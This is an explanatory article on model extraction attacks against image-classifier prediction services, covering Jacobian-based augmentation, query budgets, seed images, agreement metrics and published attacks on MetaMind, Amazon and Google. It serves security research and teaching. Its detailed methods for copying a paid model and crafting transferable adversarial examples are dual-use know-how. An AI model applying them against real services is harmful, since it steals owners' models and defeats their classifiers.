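# Model extraction attacks on image classifiers: how seed images, synthetic images and query budgets determine surrogate agreement

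## What is model extraction, and how is agreement measured?

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the types of road sign. Companies often keep a trained classifier on their own servers and sell access through a prediction interface, where a customer sends an image and receives the classifier's answer. The customer never sees the parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine every answer. In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker sends images to the interface, records the answers, and uses the pairs of image and answer to build a copy. The classifier under attack is the target model and the copy is the surrogate model, which many papers call a substitute, a clone or a knockoff.

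Interfaces return two main kinds of answer. A hard label names only the most probable class. A probability answer gives a number for every class, and the numbers add up to one. For a scanned 7, it might give 0.90 for "7" and 0.08 for "1", with the rest spread over the other digits. The hard label for the same scan is just "7", so the attacker cannot tell a near-certain classification from a close call. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five machine-learning services, four of which returned such confidence values along with the label. Some answers fall between the two kinds, such as the probabilities of only the top few classes. Logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities, give more information than the probabilities themselves.

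### What the attacker wants and knows

One motive for extracting a model is to stop paying for queries, which an attacker with a good surrogate can do. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries in 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues. The other main motive is to prepare a further attack. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier assign the wrong class, though a person notices nothing wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows a stop sign altered so that a neural network classified it as a yield sign. The usual methods for computing such a change need the gradient, which describes how the classifier's output responds to each pixel. A prediction interface does not supply the gradient, but the attacker can compute gradients on the surrogate, use them to craft the adversarial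 example, and submit it to the target.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls the two aims of model extraction theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a surrogate that predicts correctly, and has no use for the target's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the surrogate to make the same mistakes as the target, because the goal is to find the target's weak spots.

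Papers differ considerably in what they assume the attacker knows. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who receives only hard labels, has a small set of representative images, and knows nothing about the target's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) or its training data. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, may receive either labels or probabilities, and has a few natural samples of each class. Juuti and colleagues justify the last assumption by arguing that a paying customer must understand what the classes mean, and so can guess what the inputs look like.

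Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of machine-learning models, of which 47 concern image classifiers. They sort the attacks on image classifiers by the images available to the attacker:

- images from the same distribution as the target's training data;
- images from the same problem domain but a different distribution, such as digits in someone else's handwriting;
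- images that have nothing to do with the task;
- no real images at all.

A score from an attacker in the first position is not a fair benchmark for one in the last.

All of these attackers work under a query budget, the total number of images they may submit. Fees are one reason to keep it small. Another is that the owner may notice and block an account that sends a long run of odd queries.

### The extraction loop

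Most attacks that begin with a few images follow one procedure, which Juuti and colleagues set out in general form:

1. The attacker collects the seed samples, for example ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker submits them to the target and stores each image with the answer.
3. The attacker chooses an architecture and training settings for the surrogate and trains it on the stored pairs.
4. The attacker makes synthetic samples, either by altering images already in the set or by generating new ones. In Jacobian-based augmentation, the best-known method, the surrogate's own gradients determine how each image changes.
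5. The attacker submits all or some of the synthetic samples to the target and adds the new pairs to the set.
6. The attacker retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set and goes back to step 4, until the budget is spent.

One pass through steps 4 to 6 is an augmentation round. The surrogate is the product of the attack, but the attacker also uses it to choose the next queries, so those queries will be poorly chosen early on, when the surrogate has learned little. An attacker with many suitable photographs can skip the synthetic steps and train the surrogate on the target's outputs for real images.

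### Why attackers imitate deep classifiers

For the simplest models an attacker need not train anything. Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of input values and w the list of weights. Anyone who receives p can undo the conversion:

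w·x + β = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The attacker chose x and has seen p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. Each answer gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and d + 1 linearly independent equations determine them all. For example, if a model with a single input value returns 0.731 for x = 0, then β = 1. If it returns 0.953 for x = 1, then w + β = 3, so w = 2, and the attacker has the whole model after two queries. A model that takes 28 × 28 greyscale images would require 785 queries.

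Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on a logistic regression for each of their two-class datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tested. At Google's price, each extraction would have cost less than ten cents. The attack doesn't work with hard labels, because a label shows only whether w·x + β is positive or negative, which gives an inequality instead of an equation. For models with several classes and for small neural networks, their label-only attacks took up to 100 times as many queries.

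The method fails on neural networks even when probabilities are available. A network passes its input through one or more hidden layers, each with a non-linear step, so the answers give non-linear equations that nobody can solve by rearranging. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted a candidate network by gradient descent until its probabilities fitted the recorded ones. An attacker who does this is training a surrogate rather than strictly solving for the target's parameters, and the search can settle on a network that fits the answers closely but differs from the target. Still, for a target with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries (five per parameter) gave a copy that matched it on 99.96% of test inputs. The smallest target in *PRADA*, a digit classifier, has 486,011 parameters, so five queries per parameter would come to about 2.4 million.

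Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot collect the target's answers to every possible input, because an image of 784 pixels with 256 possible values each can take 256^784 forms. The answers also do not determine a unique set of parameters. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Jagielski and colleagues explain that doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every answer unchanged. The most an attacker can hope for is functional equivalence, where the surrogate gives the same output as the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that for some networks this takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the width of the network.

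These are worst cases, and researchers have since recovered the parameters of some trained networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the boundaries between pieces reveal the weights of individual units. Jagielski and colleagues used this in 2019 on networks with one hidden layer, given high-precision logits. By August 2026, researchers had extended the method to small image classifiers. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998, with about 164 million queries to the raw outputs. A companion paper on hard labels, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), recovered the same layers with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours.

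Depth remains the obstacle to recovering a network in full. As far as the first of these papers could establish, the deepest network anyone had fully recovered from raw outputs had three hidden layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that, for hard labels, a single unit that is almost always active can halt the standard procedure, and that observing such a unit in its inactive state becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. By comparison, ResNet34, the most common target in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, has 34 layers, and Juuti and colleagues stopped at around 100,000 queries. With a target that deep and a query budget that size, the practical approach is to approximate the target's behaviour and then measure how good the approximation is.

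### Accuracy, agreement and transferability

Four image datasets recur in these measurements. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale scans of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and split, but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories instead of digits. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains 39,209 training and 12,630 test photographs of road signs in 43 classes. Researchers usually resize these photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, also at 32 × 32 pixels.

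Let T(x) be the label that the target assigns to image x, S(x) the surrogate's label, and y the true class. The sign # stands for "the number of images for which". On a test set of N natural images that neither model has seen in training:

accuracy of the surrogate = #{ S(x) = y } / N

test agreement = #{ S(x) = T(x) } / N

Jagielski and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the share of test inputs on which the two models agree. Tramèr and colleagues instead report the share on which the models differ.

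Random agreement uses the same count on a different set, M images whose pixel values come from a uniform random draw:

random agreement = #{ S(u) = T(u) } / M

Juuti and colleagues drew 4,000 such images, and Tramèr and colleagues drew 10,000. The images look like television static. The measure estimates the share of the entire input space on which the surrogate agrees with the target, and almost none of that space resembles a photograph. It can therefore differ from test agreement. In the MNIST experiments of Juuti and colleagues, the attack with the best random agreement did poorly on real digits.

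Transferability belongs to the reconnaissance aim. The attacker takes K images, crafts an adversarial version x′ of each on the surrogate, and submits the results to the target:

transferability = #{ T(x′) ≠ T(x) } / K

Transferability differs from the success rate on the surrogate, which is nearly always higher. On GTSRB, Papernot and colleagues misled their surrogates with more than 98.98% of the altered images at one strength of alteration, while the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of them. Juuti and colleagues add a stricter, targeted version that counts an image only if the target assigns it the wrong class the attacker chose. Transferability also depends on how strongly the attacker may alter each image, and this limit varies so widely between papers that their figures are seldom comparable.

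Accuracy and agreement are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ. Of ten photographs, eight show speed-limit signs and two show stop signs. The target misclassifies photographs 8 and 10. Surrogates A and B are two attempts to copy the target.

| Image | True class | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | limit | limit | limit | limit |
| 7 | limit | limit | limit | stop |
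| 8 | limit | stop | stop | limit |
| 9 | stop | stop | stop | limit |
| 10 | stop | limit | limit | stop |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with target | | | 100% | 60% |

Both surrogates classify eight of the ten images correctly. A makes the same two mistakes as the target and agrees with it on every image. B classifies images 8 and 10 correctly but makes two mistakes of its own, so it differs from the target on four images. A and B are equally useful to someone who only needs to read signs, but A looks like a much better stand-in for the target when crafting adversarial examples. A third surrogate with no errors would score 100% on accuracy but only 80% on agreement. Tramèr and colleagues also note that a copy can predict the true labels better than the target does and still match the target poorly.

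The accuracies of the two models limit how much they can agree. If the target has accuracy a and the surrogate accuracy b, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of the images, so agreement is at least that high. Agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|, because one model must be right and the other wrong on at least |a − b| of the images. With a = b = 0.8, the limits are 60% and 100%, as in the example. For accurate targets the range is narrow. The MNIST targets in *PRADA* averaged 98% accuracy, and a surrogate with 95% accuracy must agree with such a target on 93% to 97% of the images, whether or not it has learned any of the target's peculiarities. High agreement on an easy task therefore mostly reflects that both models are usually right. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a surrogate trained on 4,000 answers from a target with 95.75% accuracy reached 86.51% accuracy and 87.37%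 agreement, less than a percentage point apart.

### The F-score in *PRADA*

Juuti and colleagues do not report test agreement as a plain share of equal labels. They use a macro-averaged F-score, with the target's labels in the role of the correct answers. For each class c it combines two questions. Of the images that the surrogate puts in c, how many does the target put there as well (precision)? And of the images that the target puts in c, how many does the surrogate also put there (recall)? The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to

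F(c) = 2 × #{ S(x) = c and T(x) = c } / ( #{ S(x) = c } + #{ T(x) = c } )

The macro average is the mean of F(c) over all classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) stresses that this mean is unweighted, so a class with 20 images counts as much as a class with 2,000.

Juuti and colleagues used the macro-averaged F-score because some GTSRB classes have far fewer images than others. Suppose a surrogate labels all ten photographs in the table "limit". It agrees with the target on eight of them, or 80%. Its F-score is 16/18, or 0.89, for speed limits and 0 for stop signs, so its macro average is only 0.44, because it has learned nothing about the rarer sign. Surrogate B, which has 60% agreement, has a macro average of 0.375, while surrogate A has a perfect score on both measures.

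F-scores are not directly comparable with the results of Papernot, Tramèr, Jagielski and their colleagues, who all count how often two models give the same label. An F-score of 0.60 does not mean that the models agreed on 60% of the images. The two measures should be close on MNIST, where the classes are of similar size. On GTSRB, the F-score can be lower than the share of equal labels if the surrogate does worse on the rare signs than on the common ones, or higher if it does better on them.

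It is also unclear how *PRADA* calculates macro F1, because Juuti and colleagues give no formula where they define the metric. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two calculations in use under that name. One averages the F-scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. Comparisons between attacks within *PRADA* are unaffected, since the same measure applies to all of them. Comparing its GTSRB scores with agreement rates from other papers is riskier, and neither can be converted into the other without the counts for each class.

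## How does Jacobian-based augmentation turn a few seed images into a training set?

A surrogate trained on only 100 digit images copies the target poorly, so the attacker needs more images to submit. Papernot and colleagues tried picking new query points with Gaussian noise, which is easy to generate, but the surrogates failed to learn. They suspected that noise is too unlike the images the target was built to classify. Their alternative, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, starts from real images and alters each one in a direction computed from the surrogate. They described the method in 2016 and published the final version in 2017.

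### The algorithm

The algorithm follows the extraction loop from the previous section and adds a fixed rule for making the synthetic samples. As before, T(x) is the target's hard label for image x. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the surrogate gives to class c, and let λ be the step size. In each round, the attacker takes every image x in the set, looks up its class c = T(x), and computes a new image:

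x′ = x + λ · sign(∇p_c(x))

Papernot and colleagues suggest using a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns, as the surrogate. In each round, the attacker keeps every image in the set and adds one altered version of each, including those added in earlier rounds. The attacker stops after a preset number of trainings and keeps the last surrogate.

The published algorithm also resubmits every old image in every round. Starting from 100 seeds, an attacker who followed it literally would make 100 + 200 + 400 + … + 6,400 = 12,700 queries by the sixth round, for a set of only 6,400 images. An attacker who stores the answers needs to submit each image only once. CleverHans, a library of attack code, has a tutorial script for this attack, *mnist_blackbox.py*, which submits only the new half of the set.

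### The Jacobian and its sign

The Jacobian of a classifier is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the probability of that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. For an MNIST classifier, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns, and its values differ from image to image. For each image, the algorithm needs only the row for the class that the target predicted, which is the gradient ∇p_c(x) in the formula. The attacker computes this row from the surrogate's parameters, without querying the target.

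The sign function turns every positive entry into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so each pixel moves by exactly λ, whatever the size of its derivative. A step proportional to the gradient would barely change the image when the network gives one class a probability near 1, because the gradient is then close to zero. If no pixel may move by more than λ, no other step changes a linear function more than the sign step. Papernot and colleagues set λ to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 25 of the 255 grey levels.

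Jacobian-based augmentation follows the gradient because some directions need more data than others. Where the classifier's output hardly changes, the attacker can infer the labels of nearby images from one labelled image, but where it changes quickly, the attacker needs several to locate the boundary between classes. The attacker doesn't know the directions in which the target's output changes, so they use the surrogate's as a guess.

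A two-pixel image is enough to show one step. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the surrogate computes

z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

so that a bright first pixel favours A and a bright second pixel favours B. The seed is x = (0.5, 0.4), and the target labels it A. The surrogate has z = 0.2 and p_A = 0.55, so it also chooses A, though only just. The gradient of p_A is

p_A (1 − p_A) × (4, −2) = (0.99, −0.50)

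and its sign is (+1, −1). With λ = 0.1 the new image is (0.6, 0.3), where z = 0.8 and p_A = 0.69. The attacker now submits (0.6, 0.3). If the target answers A, the surrogate was right and the new pair changes little. If it answers B, the surrogate has the wrong idea of where A lies, and retraining will shift the weights.

### Two versions with opposite signs

In the example, the new image is further inside class A than the seed because the formula of Papernot and colleagues adds the gradient of the output for the assigned label, which raises that label's score. Juuti and colleagues describe the same attack differently. They say the attacker adds the sign of the gradient of the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimize. They call the result identical to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard one-step method for making adversarial examples.

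The two formulas point in opposite directions. The usual loss for a hard label c is −ln p_c(x), and its gradient is

∇(−ln p_c(x)) = −∇p_c(x) / p_c(x)

Since p_c(x) is positive, every entry of the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the matching entry of ∇p_c(x), so adding the loss gradient's sign is the same as subtracting the output gradient's sign. For the two-pixel seed, the loss version produces (0.4, 0.5) instead of (0.6, 0.3). There z = −0.4 and p_A = 0.40, so the surrogate now classifies the image as B. One step has moved the image across the surrogate's decision boundary, the line where its prediction switches from one class to the other.

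The output version produces images that the surrogate classifies more confidently than before, and the target's labels can show that this confidence was misplaced. The loss version produces images that the surrogate classifies with low confidence or has just begun to label differently, so the target's labels can show small errors in the surrogate's boundary. The two versions swap roles if the surrogate and the target label the starting image differently, because the image is then on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary, and raising the score of the target's label moves it towards that boundary.

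It is unclear which version Papernot and colleagues intended. Their stated rationale, that the attacker should explore directions in which the output varies, fits both, because each direction can be followed forwards or backwards. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) prints the same plus sign with the output's Jacobian. The CleverHans script also takes the Jacobian of the surrogate's probabilities and passes a positive λ to the function that makes the new images, although that function is defined in another file. However, *Transferability in Machine Learning* includes a variant for support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries, and this variant subtracts the direction of the assigned class to find samples near the boundary. These surrogates matched only about 12% of a neural network's labels, close to chance for ten classes,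 but for reasons unrelated to the sign, so the result does not show which sign is better.

Papers may use "the Papernot attack" to mean either version. If the code of Juuti and colleagues follows their text, their results for this attack come from stepping in the opposite direction to the published formula.

### How the number of queries grows

Each round doubles the training set, so an attacker who starts with n seeds has submitted n × 2^r images after r rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 800 images after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten, by which point only 0.1% are natural images. The last round uses half of all the queries, so the attacker has to decide whether to double the number of queries before seeing the next round's results.

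A published count of six rounds can mean six trainings or six augmentations. The CleverHans script starts with 150 images and is set to six rounds, but it skips the augmentation after the last training. It therefore augments five times and ends with 4,800 images, whereas six augmentations would give 9,600. It also uses the true labels of the 150 seeds instead of querying the target for them, so it makes only 4,650 queries.

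Doubling the number of images does not double the information in them. Juuti and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network trained on two-dimensional points in three classes. They applied six successive steps of the loss version to points and plotted the results. After the first step, the synthetic samples began to overlap and the method generated no new points, so the target's answers would have added nothing. They explain that this happens if training changes the surrogate too little between rounds, because each step then moves points toward the same neighbouring class.

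A short derivation, which is plain arithmetic and not a result from *PRADA*, shows how severe the overlap can become. Suppose the gradient has the same sign pattern s for every image that descends from a seed x, in every round. The first round adds x + λs. In the second round, x produces x + λs again, while x + λs produces x + 2λs. The set now holds four images, two of them identical. After r rounds, every image has the form

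x + kλs, with k = 0, 1, 2, …, r

where k is the number of steps between it and the seed. There are 2^r images but only r + 1 values of k, so at most r + 1 of the images are distinct.

| Rounds | Images per seed | Distinct images per seed if signs never change | Total images from 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 800 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 102,400 |

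After ten rounds, 252 of the 1,024 images from each seed have k = 5. An attacker with 100 seeds would hold 102,400 images, at most 1,100 of them distinct.

This is the worst case. In practice, most copies will not be exact, because retraining changes the surrogate and a deep network's gradient varies from one image to the next, so some pixels will move differently. A careful attacker can also delete exact duplicates before submitting any queries. Near-duplicates are the bigger problem, since they look like new queries but get almost the same answers. In the MNIST experiments of Juuti and colleagues, random agreement stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 queries. They suspected that the limits of FGSM were responsible, but did not isolate the cause. They avoided some of the overlap by steering images towards randomly chosen classes, one of several variants compared in a later section.

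A related problem is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker has to clip any that leave this range. After ten steps in one direction with λ = 0.1, every pixel that moves ends at 0 or 1, whatever its value in the seed. The image becomes a black-and-white picture of the sign pattern, with no trace of the original digit.

### Periodic steps and reservoir sampling

Clipping was the reason that Papernot and colleagues gave for their first refinement, the periodic step size. They noticed that synthetic images leave the valid range after a few rounds, and that reversing the direction from time to time improved the surrogate. The step in round r, counting from 0, becomes

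λ_r = λ × (−1)^⌊r/τ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 3, the attacker adds the sign pattern in rounds 0 to 2, subtracts it in rounds 3 to 5, adds it again in rounds 6 to 8, and so on. They recommend setting τ to the number of rounds after which augmentation stops helping much. Shrinking the step over time brought no substantial gain.

Reversal does not remove the overlap. If the signs never change, ten rounds with τ = 3 contain six forward and four backward steps, so k runs from −4 to 6, which again gives 11 distinct images. But the images lie on both sides of the seed and closer to it, and fewer pixels hit their limits. Reversal also makes the disagreement about the plus sign less important, because both versions step in both directions and differ only in which direction comes first.

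The second refinement, reservoir sampling, addresses the doubling. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker no longer augments the whole set, but draws κ images from it at random and augments only those. The procedure fills κ places with the first κ images. It then goes through the rest of the set and lets each later image replace an earlier choice with a probability that shrinks as the count rises, which gives every image the same chance of selection. From then on, each round costs κ queries, so after r rounds the total is

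n × 2^σ + κ × (r − σ)

instead of n × 2^r. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds cost 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* tested both refinements on MNIST, starting from the first 100 test images with λ = 0.1. The surrogate was a deep neural network, and the targets were five kinds of classifier, each trained on 50,000 digits. The table gives the percentage of test labels on which surrogate and target agreed at r = 9. At that point, the formulas give 51,200 queries without reservoir sampling and 3,200 with it.

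| Target | Basic method | Periodic step | Periodic step and reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 78.01 | 89.28 | 82.90 |
| Logistic regression | 82.17 | 89.16 | 83.33 |
| Support vector machine | 79.68 | 83.79 | 77.22 |
| Decision tree | 62.75 | 61.10 | 48.62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83 | 85.67 | 82.46 |

The periodic step raised agreement for four of the five targets, by 11 percentage points for the neural network, without requiring extra queries. Reservoir sampling cut the number of queries sixteenfold but lost some or all of that gain. Using both refinements gave higher agreement than using neither for the neural network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, but lower agreement for the support vector machine and the decision tree. Papernot and colleagues' claim that the combination still beats the basic method therefore holds for only three of the five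 targets. The decision tree was the hardest target throughout, possibly because its output changes in jumps rather than along a smooth slope that the surrogate could imitate.

Step size affected the surrogate's accuracy less than step direction did. Papernot and colleagues reported that other values of λ changed accuracy by no more than 3%, though large steps made training less stable and small ones made it slower. Large steps also reduced transferability in their tests. Juuti and colleagues later found that larger steps improved both agreement and transferability on MNIST, but they had also changed the training procedure and how they made the images.

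### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues wanted a target they knew as little about as a real attacker would. They used MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on data customers uploaded and returned only hard labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and, 36 hours later, received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose architecture and training procedure they could not see.

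They attacked it with 150 seeds from the MNIST test set and, separately, with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They trained the surrogate, a small convolutional network, from scratch in each round, with ten passes over the data. With the MNIST seeds, its accuracy on the test digits not used as seeds rose from 24.86% before any augmentation to 65.38% after two rounds and 80.36% after four. Two more rounds quadrupled the number of images but raised accuracy only to 81.20%.

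They then used FGSM on the surrogate to alter all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and submitted the results to MetaMind. The service misclassified 84.24% of them, compared with 78.72% when the surrogate was trained from the handmade seeds.

Transferability figures depend on how much each pixel is allowed to change. On a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the same kind of attack succeeded with 22.35% of images at a limit of 0.25 and 85.22% at a limit of 0.5. In 2018, Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST targets at a limit of almost exactly 0.25 and reached 24.4% with FGSM after ten rounds. They attribute the gap from the original results to the unknown architecture of the original target, but the lower limit could explain much of it. Random changes of similar size fooled their targets only 7.5% of the time, so the surrogate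 clearly helped. With the same surrogates, a method that takes many small steps instead of one raised the rate to 57.4%.

Amazon and Google also offered services that trained a classifier on uploaded data, and neither promised to use a neural network. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to both and obtained target classifiers with about 92% accuracy. They started from 100 seed images and tried two surrogates, a deep network and a logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each service misclassified when each pixel could change by at most 0.3.

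| Queries | Amazon, deep network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (basic, three rounds) | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6,400 (basic, six rounds) | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000 (both refinements, six rounds) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The best-known figures from these attacks, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from logistic-regression surrogates after 800 queries. Amazon's result is weak evidence about deep classifiers because, according to the service's documentation, the target was also a logistic regression. Google did not disclose its method. The two refinements cut the six-round budget from 6,400 queries to 2,000 and lowered the rate on Amazon by about one percentage point. On Google, their effect depended on the surrogate, with the rate falling by nearly six points for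 one and rising by nearly six for the other.

### Decision boundaries and accuracy

Papernot and colleagues designed the augmentation to approximate the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise accuracy, so they did not regard the surrogate's 81% accuracy as a failure, though it is low for MNIST. An adversarial example has to cross one of the target's boundaries. If the surrogate's boundaries run in roughly the right direction near an image, the attacker can use them to work out how to perturb that image, even if the surrogate misclassifies many others.

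To check this, they computed the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel of the 10,000 test digits, for both the surrogate and the target. In the centre of the image, where the digits are, the signs matched more often than the roughly half expected by chance, and the match improved from the start of the attack to the third round and again by the sixth. An FGSM step depends only on these signs, so models that share more of them produce more similar adversarial examples.

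It is less clear whether a surrogate's accuracy matters for transferability. On GTSRB, Papernot and colleagues trained one surrogate from 500 seeds and two from 1,000. The first had an accuracy of 60.12%, compared with 71.42% for the others, yet its adversarial examples transferred at least about as well. They concluded that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated. On MNIST, however, they trained nine surrogates of different architectures for six rounds against the same target, and the correlation, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.88. The most accurate surrogate (82.81%) also had the highest transferability (75.74%), and the three least accurate had the three lowest rates. Part of this correlation must come from architecture, since those three were the only surrogates without convolutional layers.

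The small query budgets used in 2016 also contributed to the low accuracies. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used the same augmentation with 64,000 queries on MNIST and obtained a surrogate with about 96% accuracy, though against a different target.

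## How do the source and number of seed images affect agreement?

In Jacobian-based augmentation, every query is a seed or an image derived from one. With λ = 0.1, six rounds can change a pixel by at most 0.6, and the average image is changed in only three of the six rounds. The seeds therefore largely determine which images the attacker submits. Researchers have started attacks from natural images, images they drew themselves and random pixels.

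### Hand-drawn digits and MNIST scans

Papernot and colleagues seeded their attack on MetaMind once with 150 MNIST test images and once with their 100 trackpad drawings, ten per class. They added the drawings to rule out the possibility that the attack worked only because MNIST's test images resemble its training images.

The table shows the accuracy of the two surrogates on the 9,850 test images not used as seeds. The image counts follow from the doubling in each round.

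| Round | Images from MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Images from drawn seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The attacks differ in both the number and source of their seeds, so no single row isolates the effect of either. The total number of images explains little of the gap. The surrogate with MNIST seeds reached 65% accuracy with 600 images, while the one with drawn seeds needed 6,400 to do slightly better. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the style of the drawings and how much from having 50 fewer seeds. A longer attack might have narrowed the gap, since the surrogate with drawn seeds gained 26 points in the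 last two rounds, when the other had levelled off.

These accuracies also set upper and lower limits on agreement. The target correctly classified 94.97% of the images that MetaMind had held back from training. If it did about as well on the MNIST test set, the surrogate from drawn digits agreed with it on 62% to 72% of the test images, and the surrogate from MNIST seeds on 76% to 86%. The ranges do not overlap, so the MNIST seeds almost certainly produced higher agreement.

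The difference in transferability was smaller, about 5.5 points when each pixel could change by 0.3. The drawn seeds did worse at every limit on pixel change Papernot and colleagues tried except 0.2. An attacker who only wants adversarial examples therefore loses less by drawing the seeds than one who wants a faithful copy. Digits are much easier to draw than photographs of road signs.

### Random pixels and the line search

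An attacker who starts from random pixels needs to know only the input size. Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise and failed, but they gave no figures. Line-search retraining is a better-documented test. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and Juuti and colleagues reran it on much larger networks in 2018.

The attack begins with images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values. The attacker picks two of them, u and v, to which the target gives different labels. Somewhere on the straight line between them,

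x(t) = (1 − t) · u + t · v, with t between 0 and 1,

the label has to change. The attacker submits the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats the process. Ten queries narrow the position of the change to about a thousandth of the original distance, so the last few images lie almost on the target's decision boundary. Training on them should teach the surrogate where one class ends and another begins. Juuti and colleagues describe the search slightly differently, as one for points near the surrogate's boundary.

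Tramèr and colleagues tried this on small networks that returned only hard labels. They used 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 per network on average. The copies agreed with the targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of random inputs. The paper prints these figures with the symbol for error, evidently by mistake. The line search worked little better than submitting random inputs.

Juuti and colleagues favored the attack by giving it the target's architecture, training settings and full probabilities. The attack used a quarter of its query budget on random images and the rest on line searches. After 102,400 queries on MNIST, its surrogate had higher random agreement than the surrogates from any Jacobian-based attack in the same comparison, but its test agreement was only 6.3%. On GTSRB, test agreement was 0.2% after 110,880 queries. Targeted adversarial examples succeeded 1.1% of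 the time on MNIST and 2.1% on GTSRB.

Both agreement scores are macro-averaged F-scores, so a surrogate that scored 6.3% did not necessarily do worse than guessing. A surrogate that labelled every image "3" would agree with an accurate MNIST target on about 10% of the digits, but its F-scores would be about 0.18 for that class and 0 for the other nine, which average 1.8%. On GTSRB, a surrogate that put every photograph in one class would score about 0.2% if that class held 5% of the photographs. The GTSRB surrogate therefore scored about the same as one that always gave the same answer, though Juuti and colleagues do not report its individual predictions.

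The size of the targets explains part of the failure. On MNIST, the attacker had about 0.2 queries per target parameter, compared with 100 in the original experiments. But Juuti and colleagues also trained a surrogate for the same targets on 100 real digits, and its test agreement was 82.9%, so the content of the queries must matter more than the ratio of queries to parameters.

A short calculation shows how far random images are from digits. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a uniformly random pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The average brightness of 784 such pixels also has a mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation is only

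0.29 / √784 ≈ 0.01

so practically every random image has an average brightness between 0.46 and 0.54. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, with an average brightness of about 0.13. The line search does not close this gap, because a mixture of two images with an average brightness near 0.5 also has an average brightness near 0.5. An attacker could submit 100,000 of these images without one that looks like a digit.

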